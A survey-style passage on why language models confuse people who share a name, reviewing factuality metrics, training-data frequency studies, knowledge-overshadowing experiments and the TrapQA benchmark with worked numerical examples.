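With small changes, D-FActScore can flag individual answers. The modified method splits an answer into atomic facts, groups those that seem to concern one person, and collects the pages of everyone with that name. For each candidate k, it calculates S_k, the share of the group that k's page supports. It also calculates U, the share that at least one candidate's page supports. U − max S_k is the share of facts that fit another namesake but not the best match, which suggests a blend. The remainder, 1 − U, fits none of the candidates and may be fabrication.

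In the six-fact Hanley example, U is 1 and the best S_k is 0.67, so a third of the facts point to a second man. The Arbore problem does not arise here, because a fact counts towards a blend only if a namesake's page supports it. But a page can omit something true. If both Hanleys had lived in Evanston and only one page mentioned it, the rule would raise a false alarm. Contradictions are stronger evidence than omissions, so a checker should look at dates first. For example, a man whose page records his death in 2022 cannot have died in 1970.

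The checking step is also weaker than the formula implies. *Molecular Facts* reused 726 of the annotated AmbigBio claims and had a program check them against the namesakes' pages. With bare atomic facts, the program caught only 22.4% of the claims that annotators marked as unsupported. When GPT-4 Turbo first added a few words on who was meant, such as the person's profession, it caught 38.8%. *DnDScore* (2024) similarly checks each fact together with its context.

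D-FActScore cannot detect a coherent substitution, in which the answer describes the wrong person throughout. If a user asks about Odile Tarnbrook the soil chemist and receives an accurate biography of the cellist with the same name, D-FActScore links the group of facts to the cellist and gives a score of 100%. Evaluators can catch the error by using the question to identify the person before scoring, then checking the answer against the chemist's page alone, as *It's All Training* does with its preselected articles. This only works if the question includes more than a name.

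The procedure fails differently when a person is missing from the reference source, because true details about them look fabricated. If Wikipedia covered Jeffrey Leon Battle but not Jeffery Battle, the procedure would link the Bing blurb to the convicted man. Searching the wider web is not a simple fix. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with a LinkedIn profile and several pages of publications under the same name. Before using those pages to check a biography, someone has to solve the original problem of working out which of them belong to the same student.

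Even a listed person can be left out of the comparison. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) presents a linking method built for overshadowed names and tests it on ShadowLink, but only on entries for which an existing program had included the right answer among the candidates. That left 614 common bearers and 491 rare ones, whereas Provatorova and colleagues had used 904 of each. If the later test started from the same entries, the program had missed the right candidate for nearly half of the rare bearers, so no method choosing from its list could have identified them.

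Namesakes with similar careers are the hardest to separate. Suppose two chemists share a name, and a blended biography contains ten facts, seven of which are true of both women. If two of the others fit only the first chemist and one fits only the second, nine of the ten facts fit the first chemist and D-FActScore is 90%. The one borrowed fact may still be an important one, such as a prize or a retraction. The AmbER sets exclude such cases because Chen and colleagues removed any property that two bearers of a name had in common. In a small study using these sets, seven people chose the right person's article every time, but they were distinguishing people with different careers, such as presidents and trombonists. Two chemists in the same field would be harder to tell apart.

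## How often a person appears in training data and how accurate the answers are

Most of the tests on namesakes put the facts in the prompt. Closed-book answers depend on the training text, which may contain very little about an obscure person. The arithmetic for the two women called Odile Tarnbrook used the number of texts about the cellist and the number about the soil chemist. Several research groups have tried to get similar counts for real people and compare them with how often models answer correctly. They agree that models make more mistakes about people who appear less often, but they disagree about what to count and about whether the missing facts were never stored or are only hard to recall.

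### Three measures of how well known someone is

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions from two standard collections and counted, for each question, the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counts if it mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions by running an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks.

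Accuracy rose with the number of training documents that linked a question's subject to its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, correctly answered 25% of the questions in one collection when about ten documents made the link, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

Questions about rare subjects do not seem to be inherently harder. Human annotators who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and models that were given the right paragraph showed the same trend. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions at each level of frequency and deleted every document that linked subject and answer, about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. Its accuracy changed little on questions that had few, because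 the first model already got most of them wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence than any correlation that having more of these documents makes a model more accurate.

Accuracy correlates with the number of documents that mention the subject and the answer together. It also correlates with the number that mention the subject at all, but only because famous subjects tend to appear with the answer more often. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the subject's own count no longer predicted accuracy. Fame therefore doesn't help a model with a fact that hardly anyone has written down, such as the birthplace of a film star's grandmother.

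The counts are rough. In a sample of 300 documents that the linker had selected, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing useful. The linker also sometimes chose the wrong person. Provatorova and colleagues found that linkers tend to choose the more common bearer of a name, so a text about the chemist could easily be counted as one about the cellist. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped every question with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably failed, so their results exclude people who are truly absent from the training text.

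Searching the training text takes a lot of computation, and is impossible when a developer keeps the text private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article as a proxy for how often the web discusses that subject. Their test, PopQA, contains about 14,000 questions. The researchers took facts from the database Wikidata and inserted each subject's name into a fixed question for one of 16 relationships, such as occupation or director. GPT-3 answered about 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. Model size made little difference on those 4,000 questions, where a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and one with 20 billion scored 16%.

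Page views predicted accuracy better for some kinds of fact than for others. Models did well on questions about countries and sports even when the subject was obscure, because they could often guess the answer from the name. Some correct answers about little-known people therefore reflect no knowledge of the person. Min and colleagues describe fact-checking programs making the same kind of guess and getting it wrong. Several programs accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. Such guesses draw on everyone with a similar name, so they differ from substitution, which draws on one person.

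PopQA identifies its subjects by name. If one of its questions were "What is Odile Tarnbrook's occupation?" and the expected answer were "chemist", then "cellist" would count as an error, though many well-informed people would give that answer. Some errors on rare subjects may be of this kind. Mallen and colleagues also used a second question set, EntityQuestions, but kept only the 82% of questions whose subject's name matched exactly one Wikidata entry. This made the page views reliable but removed the cases in which a namesake could have interfered.

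### What happens to biographies as their subjects become rarer

Min and colleagues extended the comparison from single answers to whole biographies. They divided their 183 people into five levels of frequency, using either the number of times a person appears in Wikipedia, according to Kandpal's linker, or the page views of the person's article, whichever was larger. "Very rare" people had a value below 100, and "very frequent" people had 100,000 or more. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most frequent level to 16% for the rarest. Each level contained only about 37 people, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

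Taking the larger of the two numbers protects against undercounting, such as when the linker misses a mention, but not against overcounting. If the linker credits an obscure man with a famous namesake's mentions, he ends up in too high a level, and errors about him look like errors about a well-known person.

One label in the annotations could have revealed substitutions. Annotators marked a sentence's facts as irrelevant instead of false when the sentence clearly had nothing to do with the person in the prompt. One prompt asked for a biography of John Estes, and the answer described William Estes, an actor in the American police drama *Blue Bloods*. Entirely irrelevant sentences appeared in 24.7% of the biographies from PerplexityAI, which searched the web, but in only 1.3% of those from ChatGPT and 0.5% of those from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model.

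Models answering closed-book may describe the wrong person more often than these figures indicate. The Estes answer was easy to spot because the first names differed. If it had described another John Estes under his own name, the sentences would have looked relevant, and annotators would have marked them as false because the right man's page did not support them. Irrelevant and false facts lower the FActScore equally, so the fall from 80% to 16% could come from inventions, facts about namesakes, or both. The annotators also sometimes had trouble with similar names. Min and colleagues attribute 5% of the disagreements between annotators to cases involving two different entities, such as Carlos J. Alfonso and Carlos Alfonso.

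Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about obscure people and Wikipedia did not support, and searched the web for each. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. The researchers were measuring gaps in Wikipedia, so they did not check whether any of the other 27 were true of someone else with the same name.

### Counting names in the text behind OLMo

Most commercial models are trained on secret text, so nobody outside the company can count how often a person appears in it. OLMo's training text is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the entire training text of its 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The text contains 7.4 trillion tokens, and indexing it took 16 powerful computers a week.

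They measured exposure, the number of times a name or one of its aliases occurs in that text. They drew 5,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products each at random from Wikidata, and kept the 200 with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest in each category. They also had each model pick the more popular person from pairs of people, and turned the results into a ranking. The table shows how closely two other rankings of people agreed with the ranking by exposure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

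| People ranked | Wikipedia page views | Choices of the 7-billion model | Choices of the 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| 200 with the highest exposure | 0.557 | 0.533 | 0.602 |
| 200 with the lowest exposure | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.137 |

The top row overstates the agreement. Mozafari and colleagues left out people of middling fame, so each ranking mainly has to separate the very famous from the very obscure. A ranking that separated those two groups perfectly but ordered the people within each group at random would score 0.75.

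Among obscure people (the bottom row), page views were unrelated to how often the name occurs in the training text. Page views, PopQA's measure of popularity, can therefore separate celebrities from unknowns but may be of little use for ranking unknowns. The models' own choices followed exposure only slightly better than page views did. The claim that exposure explains a model's popularity judgments is well supported for famous people but only weakly supported for obscure ones.

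Wikidata lists "us" as an alias of the United States, so counting every "us" in English text would greatly overstate how often the country is mentioned. Mozafari and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 review the aliases of each person or thing and kept only those it judged to refer to nothing else. As a result, the method misses many mentions of people whom writers usually call by a surname or nickname.

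However, the filter applies only to the aliases, not the main name. If the cellist appears 90 times in the training text and the chemist ten times, a search for "Odile Tarnbrook" finds 100 occurrences and assigns all of them to each woman. Likewise, Michael Jordan the machine learning researcher would get the same count as Michael Jordan the basketball player. Obscure people with famous namesakes would therefore have counts too high for the low-exposure group, so the 200 people in the bottom row are probably obscure people with rare names.

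An entity linker uses the surrounding words to tell namesakes apart, but its mistakes favour the better-known person. Counting strings avoids that bias but doesn't distinguish between namesakes. The formula N_A/(N_A + N_B), which gives the ideal probability of answering with person A's fact, needs a reliable count for each person, which neither method provides. To get such counts for a few hundred names, a researcher would probably have to read a sample of the documents and sort them by hand.

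The OLMo study measured judgements of popularity and did not check whether the models' statements about people were true. Its results are relevant to which person a model assumes a name refers to by default, but only indirectly to accuracy.

### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

Researchers in the early studies attributed low accuracy on rare subjects to a storage problem. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of BLOOM models of different sizes on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They extrapolated from it to estimate that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, millions of times as many as BLOOM-176B has.

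Newer models do not fit that pattern. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested separately whether each fact was encoded, meaning that the model produced it when given the original context, and whether it was known, meaning that the model produced it in answer to plain questions. They asked the plain questions both with and without "thinking", or step-by-step reasoning before the answer. These are the percentages for five of the models.

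| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to directly recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and failed to recall 11% to 12% even with thinking. The smallest model, Gemma3-1b, had not stored most of the facts, which is the problem the early studies described.

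Popularity affected whether Gemini-3-Pro recalled a fact much more than whether it had encoded it. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. The model had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Together, these figures imply that it directly recalled about 60% of all the rare facts, and that only about one in seven of those it missed had not been encoded. Thinking helped more with rare facts, adding 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones.

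The gap between "encoded" and "known" facts comes partly from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, including two reverse questions that go from the fact to its subject. When Calderon and colleagues scored only the forward questions, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it gets a smaller share of ordinary questions wrong than the headline figures suggest. The encoding task also supplies about a hundred words of context, which could help a model guess, although easily guessed facts were excluded. Neither point explains why the gap is so much wider for rare facts, since the same standards applied to rare and common facts.

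These results make it somewhat more likely that substitutions happen because the model fails to recall a fact than because it never stored it. If the chemist had a Wikipedia article, a strong model would probably have stored her birth year, but her name and a short question might not be enough to retrieve it. The model could then give the cellist's birth year instead. The results don't show whether this happens, because the graders marked answers wrong without checking whether they were true of someone else.

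The facts also do not cover very obscure people. Each came from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, which had to be at least 50 words long. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia as a source of training text, and many other websites copy from it, so even a page with few readers may appear in the training text several times. The "rare" fifth may include minor footballers and small-town politicians, but it excludes people without a Wikipedia article, such as a doctoral student who has only a LinkedIn profile. The check that discarded ambiguous questions probably also removed many people with shared names. For someone mentioned on only a handful of web pages, the main problem may still be that the model has not stored the facts.

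### Facts that appear only once

Some people never appear in the training text, so better storage or recall cannot help a model with them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors in terms of the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. This rate also estimates the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone who has not yet appeared. The statistical argument for this goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. If many people have appeared only once, there are probably many more who have not appeared. A model cannot have learned these people's birthdays. If it names a date anyway, it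 will be right about once in 365 attempts, so its overall error rate will be at least 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, minus some corrections. The corrections are small when each question has many possible answers, the training text is large and the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

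The theorem allows for a model to learn a fact from a single mention, though people sometimes take it to mean the opposite. A model that memorised all 200 birthdays that appear only once would still be subject to the limit, because the errors come from people missing from its training data. The singletons only indicate how many such people there are. The theorem is therefore compatible with the high encoding rates that Calderon and colleagues found, since all their facts came from pages that were very probably in the models' training data.

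The theorem rests on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Birthdays meet this condition, but nationality does not, because a model can often guess it from the name. The questions must also come up as often as they do in the training text, but real users may ask about obscure people more or less often than writers mention them. Finally, the model must give answers about as readily as they appear in its training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though the usual way of grading models discourages that reply.

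The theorem also assumes that every question has one right answer, but "When was Odile Tarnbrook born?" has two, because the cellist and the chemist share the name. If the training text gives the cellist's birthday 90 times and never mentions the chemist, the question would look well covered in a count by name, and an ideal learner would confidently give the cellist's date to someone asking about the chemist.

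If the user adds "the soil chemist", the question has one right answer again, but that answer was not in the model's training data. The theorem predicts an error here, but not which kind. The model might fabricate a date at random, as it might for a person whose name occurs nowhere else, or it might substitute the cellist's birthday. Either counts as one error.

### More text brings more false details, even about famous people

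Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, found that language models also make false claims about well-known people, so rarity is not the whole explanation. They used Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text, so each person appears equally often in every model's training data. The models wrote biographies of 125 people, 25 from each of Min and colleagues' five levels, and a program checked the atomic facts against Wikipedia. At every level, including the most popular, the larger models wrote more facts than the smaller ones and also more false ones.

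Another model, Llama 3 8B, wrote a biography of the Spanish actress Elsa Pataky that correctly named her birthplace, her husband and several of her films. It also named her parents and two older brothers, but the checker marked all of those names as false. These errors fit what Kandpal and colleagues found about pairs, since some facts about famous people appear in few documents.

A larger model can make more false claims than a smaller one even when a lower share of its claims are false. For example, if a small model states ten facts and gets four wrong, its error rate is 40%. If a larger model states 30 and gets nine wrong, its error rate is 30%. Ivgi and colleagues describe the rate of false details as also rising with model size. Min and colleagues found that larger models were more precise in two other families, Alpaca and Vicuna.

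Some of the difference may come from how each group treated repetition. Small Pythia models tend to repeat themselves when they run out of things to write, and Ivgi and colleagues counted a repeated fact as a repetition even when it was false. When they asked for lists, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the models grew, but the number of false items, which are harder to notice, rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The Pythia models in the biography test were also pretrained but not trained as assistants, so the result may not apply to current chatbots.

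Accuracy also depends on where a fact appears in the model's answer. In the list experiments, the models usually gave correct items first, then false ones, then repetitions. Min and colleagues likewise found that accuracy declined towards the end of a biography. A model can therefore make more false claims about one of two people with equal coverage in the training text because it writes more about that person. Studies that compare obscure and famous people need to control for answer length.

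Ivgi and colleagues also asked the models to list works by invented people, after checking that nobody had those names. One prompt asked for 25 manga by a "Haru Tanemura". In Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, about 15% of the items were new false titles, compared with more than 30% in larger ones. Much of the rest were repetitions. The models therefore produced confident errors even when the person had no real namesake. Some of the titles may still have belonged to artists with similar names, but the scoring would not have shown this.

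### Why a low count does not point to a namesake

These studies vary how often one person or fact appears. The chance of a substitution also depends on how often the namesake appears, which none of them measured. For example, three soil chemists might each appear in ten documents. The first has a unique name, the second shares hers with a cellist who appears in 90 documents, and the third shares hers with a film star who appears in 9,990. Given only the name, an ideal predictor would produce the right chemist's facts every time in the first case, one time in ten in the second and one time in a thousand in the third. A graph of accuracy against document count would put all three chemists at the same position on the document-count axis.

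Well-known people are also at risk of substitution when a namesake is mentioned far more often. Thousands of documents mention the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, and any of these measures would rank him as well known if it could isolate his mentions. A model may still substitute the basketball player, who has far more mentions.

An unusual name makes a model less likely to confuse a person with someone else, but it doesn't help the model know more about that person. The entity linker REL struggled with rare entries only when they shared a name with a common one. If language models behave the same way, their low accuracy on rare people reflects two groups, people they know little about and people they confuse with a namesake. GPT-3 missed 81% of PopQA's least popular questions, but the share of those errors that were true statements about a namesake is unknown, and could be anywhere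 from almost none to a large part.

Existing data could narrow that range. Researchers could divide people who rarely appear in the training data into those with unique names and those with better-known namesakes, match the two groups for document count, and compare their error rates. They could then check each wrong answer against the namesakes' pages. Some answers would match by chance, because many people are American or were born in London, so researchers would also need to check the same answers against the pages of unrelated people with similar careers. If the answers matched the namesakes more often, the difference would show how much of the error comes from the shared name, though only an experiment that changes the namesake's frequency while holding the obscure person's constant could establish the cause.

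## Experiments on when the better-known person or fact wins

In an experiment, researchers can decide how often each of two rival facts appears in a training set, or which two people a model has to tell apart.

### First names that led to celebrities

In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) ran an early version of the experiment using only first names. They gave language models from 2018 and 2019 prompts ending in a first name and recorded the most probable next word. After "Donald" alone, GPT2-XL, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. When an opening about a CNN report preceded the name, the probability was 99.0%. When the opening was "I want to introduce you to my best friend", where a politician makes little sense, it was still 34.1%.

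The surrounding words could also change which celebrity the model named. After "Marco", it predicted "Rubio" (98.1%) in the CNN sentence but "Polo" (68.4%) in a sentence about a new biography. The training text mattered too. Averaged over four kinds of opening, GPT2-XL gave the expected surname for 44.7% of the names on a list of people in the news, while an older model trained on fiction did so for 5.3%.

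Shwartz and colleagues then tested whether this bias toward famous people could harm performance on an unrelated task. They wrote 26 question templates with blanks for two names and swapped the names, which should not affect a model's understanding of the text. Swapping changed the predictions of RoBERTa-large, a model trained for reading comprehension, in 9.8% of cases on average and in 34.6% of those involving "Hillary". Versions trained on puzzles with many interchangeable names changed their predictions in 2.5% of cases or fewer. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that seeing so many names used generically weakened the models' association of names with celebrities.

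A model given only a first name can still choose the surname, but when two people share a full name, identifying the right one depends on how well the model uses the rest of the prompt.

### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

Models sometimes ignore part of a prompt even when nobody's name is in it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that lists Yoshua Bengio, a man, when someone asks for female researchers in deep learning. They call this knowledge overshadowing. If A is the dominant part of the prompt ("deep learning") and B is the neglected part ("female"), then

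p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A).

The model answers as if B were missing. With namesakes, A would be the name and B the detail that identifies the right person.

The researchers first looked for the effect in OLMo-7B. Its list of outstanding female AI scientists included Bengio and Yann LeCun. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The zero is probably an undercount, since the model's list began with a correct answer, Fei-Fei Li.

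To get exact counts, they built their own training sets. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, includes one of them. Each item asks where an event took place, describes the event and gives a city as the answer. The answer is Dubai for five different events and Istanbul for one, in which the company Majorette moves its headquarters. The facts are invented, so the model can't know them already. If the trained model answers "Dubai" to the Majorette question, the common answer has displaced the rare one.

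The earlier formula N_A/(N_A + N_B) does not justify that error, because this prompt mentions the event that determines the answer. An ideal predictor would answer "Istanbul" even if Dubai were a thousand times as common.

Zhang and colleagues measure the error with a relative rate, R = HR/RR. HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, and RR is how often it gives that answer where it is correct. If a model says "Dubai" in 90% of its answers about the Dubai events and in 45% of its answers about Majorette, R is 50%. If it ignored which event the question was about, R would be 100%.

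### The log-linear law

The 2025 paper gives three formulas for how R rises:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c).

P is relative popularity, the number of statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. L is relative length, explained below, and S is the number of parameters in the model. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Because of the logarithm, raising P from 10:1 to 20:1 adds as many points to R as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1.

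This worked example uses numbers from the 2024 experiments, in which Llama-2-7B learned invented events with random future dates at four levels of imbalance. The right-hand column gives values from a line drawn through the first and last measurements, with α = 24.8 points for each tenfold increase and P_c = 0.144.

| Common to rare facts | Measured R | R from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 45.7% | 45.7% |
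| 25:1 | 50.4% | 55.6% |
| 50:1 | 58.8% | 63.0% |
| 100:1 | 70.5% | 70.5% |

The formula's estimates are four or five points too high in the middle, which is tolerable. Zhang and colleagues achieved about the same accuracy on a harder test. They fitted the formulas to models trained from scratch on random tokens, then predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, which is four points when the true rate is 50%.

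The line can't hold at every ratio, because with these constants R would pass 100% at about 1,550:1, and the imbalance between real namesakes can easily be larger than that. On the random-token data in the 2024 paper, Llama-2-7B had already reached 100.0% at 100:1. The law describes moderate imbalances in small artificial training sets, so applying it to two people's page views wouldn't give a reliable error rate.

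Relative length (L) is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the words that distinguish the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word "singer" is one token and the other words are six tokens, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. The model answered "Kim Jong Un".

This formula implies that describing Odile Tarnbrook, the soil chemist, in more detail would lead to fewer substitutions. If we count words instead of tokens, "When was the chemist Odile Tarnbrook born?" has seven words, of which only "chemist" distinguishes her, so L is again 7. "When was Odile Tarnbrook, who teaches soil chemistry in Leeds, born?" has eleven words, six of them distinguishing, so L is 1.8. But the measurements come from models trained on data with different values of L, and the evidence that rewording a question has the same effect on an already trained model is anecdotal. For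 instance, GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short and 50% when it was long.

The claim about model size is the weakest of the three. In the 2024 random-token tests, the average R of the Pythia models rose from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion, mostly in the last increase in size. At 100:1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest. Other families had higher rates at 6 or 7 billion parameters, but they also differed in their earlier training.

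### Removing a detail to see whether it mattered

If a word in the prompt influenced the answer, removing it should change the answer. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a detector that runs before the model has written anything. A program hides one token of the prompt X at a time, which gives a shortened prompt X′, and compares the probabilities of each plausible next token y:

log [p(y | X) / p(y | X′)].

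A value near zero means the hidden token made no difference to y. The detector sums the negative values and adds a reward for tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt. The paper treats those tokens as having escaped overshadowing, yet a positive total triggers the detector. Before reusing the score, it is worth checking its sign on known cases.

The detector predicted errors with 18.1% to 53.3% accuracy across seven tasks. Asking the model beforehand whether it was confident achieved at most 5.3%. The 2024 abstract reports up to 82% for an earlier version, but that is an F-score, so it isn't comparable to these accuracy figures. The accuracy figures also don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

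The group's remedy, contrastive decoding, uses the same two sets of probabilities. It ranks each plausible token by log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′), which favours tokens that the neglected word made more likely. Suppose a model gives the cellist's birth year, 1931, a probability of 0.90 after the bare name and 0.80 after "the soil chemist Odile Tarnbrook". The chemist's birth year, 1974, rises from 0.05 to 0.12. Ordinary decoding still picks 1931. Contrastive decoding compares the ratios 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 and 0.12/0.05 = 2.4, and picks 1974.

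On invented event dates, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.4% to 65.0% for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 39.5% to 61.2% for Mistral-7b. It slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.7% to 41.2%. Reasoning step by step didn't help on the event dates.

The method works in the example because the model had learned that the chemist was born in 1974. If it hadn't, the words "soil chemist" might still raise the probability of some random year, say 1962 from 0.01 to 0.02. That year would then have the best ratio, and the method would replace the famous namesake's birth year with a made-up one.

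The detector has another weakness when a question gives a name and an occupation. Removing "basketball player" from a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan hardly changes the answer, nor should it, because the model already describes him when given the name alone. An unchanged answer shows that the detail had no effect, but this suggests an error only if the detail rules out the person the model describes by default.

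Replacing the identifying detail in a question would be more informative than removing it. If a model gives 1931 as the birth year of both "the soil chemist Odile Tarnbrook" and "the cellist Odile Tarnbrook", either one woman did both jobs, two women were born in the same year, or at least one answer is wrong. Replacing the detail also works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. No version of the test helps when the user gives only a name, because there is no detail to remove or replace.

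### TrapQA: two similar scientists and one decisive fact

The overshadowing experiments control frequency exactly but use made-up facts and small models. A newer test, TrapQA, uses real people and much stronger models, but the frequencies are unknown. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built it for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and one half of it has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists.

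A program compared the profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages, with their names removed, and found the most similar pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both scientists and added a fact that excludes one. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model being tested must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize.

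In separate conversations, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions, called probes, about the same fact: did Einstein receive the prize, and did Witten? If a model answers both correctly but still chooses Einstein on the main question, not knowing who received the prize is unlikely to be the reason. They also repeated each main question with both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Errors when both probes were right | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
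|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
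| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

When given only the names, the models had error rates from 2.50% to 37.23%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini's rates may be low partly because it wrote the questions. When given the profiles, the models almost never failed, so the comparison itself is easy and the hard part is recalling the deciding fact when they choose.

The last column probably overstates how often a model knew both facts and failed to use them, because a model can answer a yes-or-no probe correctly by luck. If it knows one fact and guesses the other at random, it will get both probes right as often as it gets exactly one right. GPT-5.2 at low effort made 134 errors on questions where it got one probe right and 198 where it got both, so luck could explain up to about two thirds of the 198. Luck could explain all of them for Claude at high effort (107 and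 66), but only a minority for Gemini at low effort (16 and 57). Some models clearly fail to use facts they can state, but how often is uncertain.

When models answered exactly one of a question's probes correctly, they all had a higher error rate on the question if they had missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than if they had missed the fact about the right one. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the rates were 46.0% and 31.8%, respectively. So knowing that Einstein won a prize helps a model reject him more than knowing that Witten didn't win it.

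### The frequency-ratio theorem and its main assumption

Hu and colleagues offer a theorem about why the wrong answer wins. In their model of the process, a prompt z activates a cue k, such as a candidate's name, and the cue retrieves a relation t, such as winning a prize. Each pair (k, t) has a share π(k, t) of the training text. With a star for the right answer and an s for the tempting wrong one, which they call the shortcut, the theorem states that

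P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)].

The symbol ≳ means "at least, approximately". The first bracket is the ratio of the two frequencies. The second compares how firmly each cue leads to its own answer, and the theorem assumes that this bracket is at least 1. If the tempting pair is nine times as common as the right one, the odds against the right answer are therefore at least about nine to one.

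This follows almost directly from the assumptions, one of which is that the prompt brings up both candidates but doesn't affect the choice between them. If that were strictly true, "never received the Nobel Prize" and "received the Nobel Prize" would produce the same choice between Einstein and Witten.

The TrapQA results don't fit such a strong assumption. A model that ignored the decisive fact and always picked the same member of a pair would do no better than guessing on questions that could go either way. If it always picked the more famous scientist, it would be wrong 61.3% of the time, because the excluded candidate is the more famous one in that share of questions. The highest observed error rate was 37.2%. This comparison is loose, because fame is only a stand-in for the frequencies in the theorem. However, adding the profiles also changed the choice in nearly every question that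 a model had got wrong. The first-name experiments show that the prompt can shift the balance between people who share a name, since changing one sentence changed whether "Marco" was taken to mean Marco Rubio or Marco Polo.

Hu and colleagues restrict the assumption to candidates who rarely appear together in the training text. They argue that when two candidates often appear together, the model may have learned which words go with each. Two obscure namesakes would seldom appear on the same page, except in a disambiguation list or where a writer warns readers not to confuse them.

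A more general version in the paper's appendix lets the prompt change the weight of each path, multiplying or dividing it by at most B. The wrong answer's paths are then certain to outweigh the right answer's if they start out more than B² times as frequent. With B = 10, the threshold is 100.

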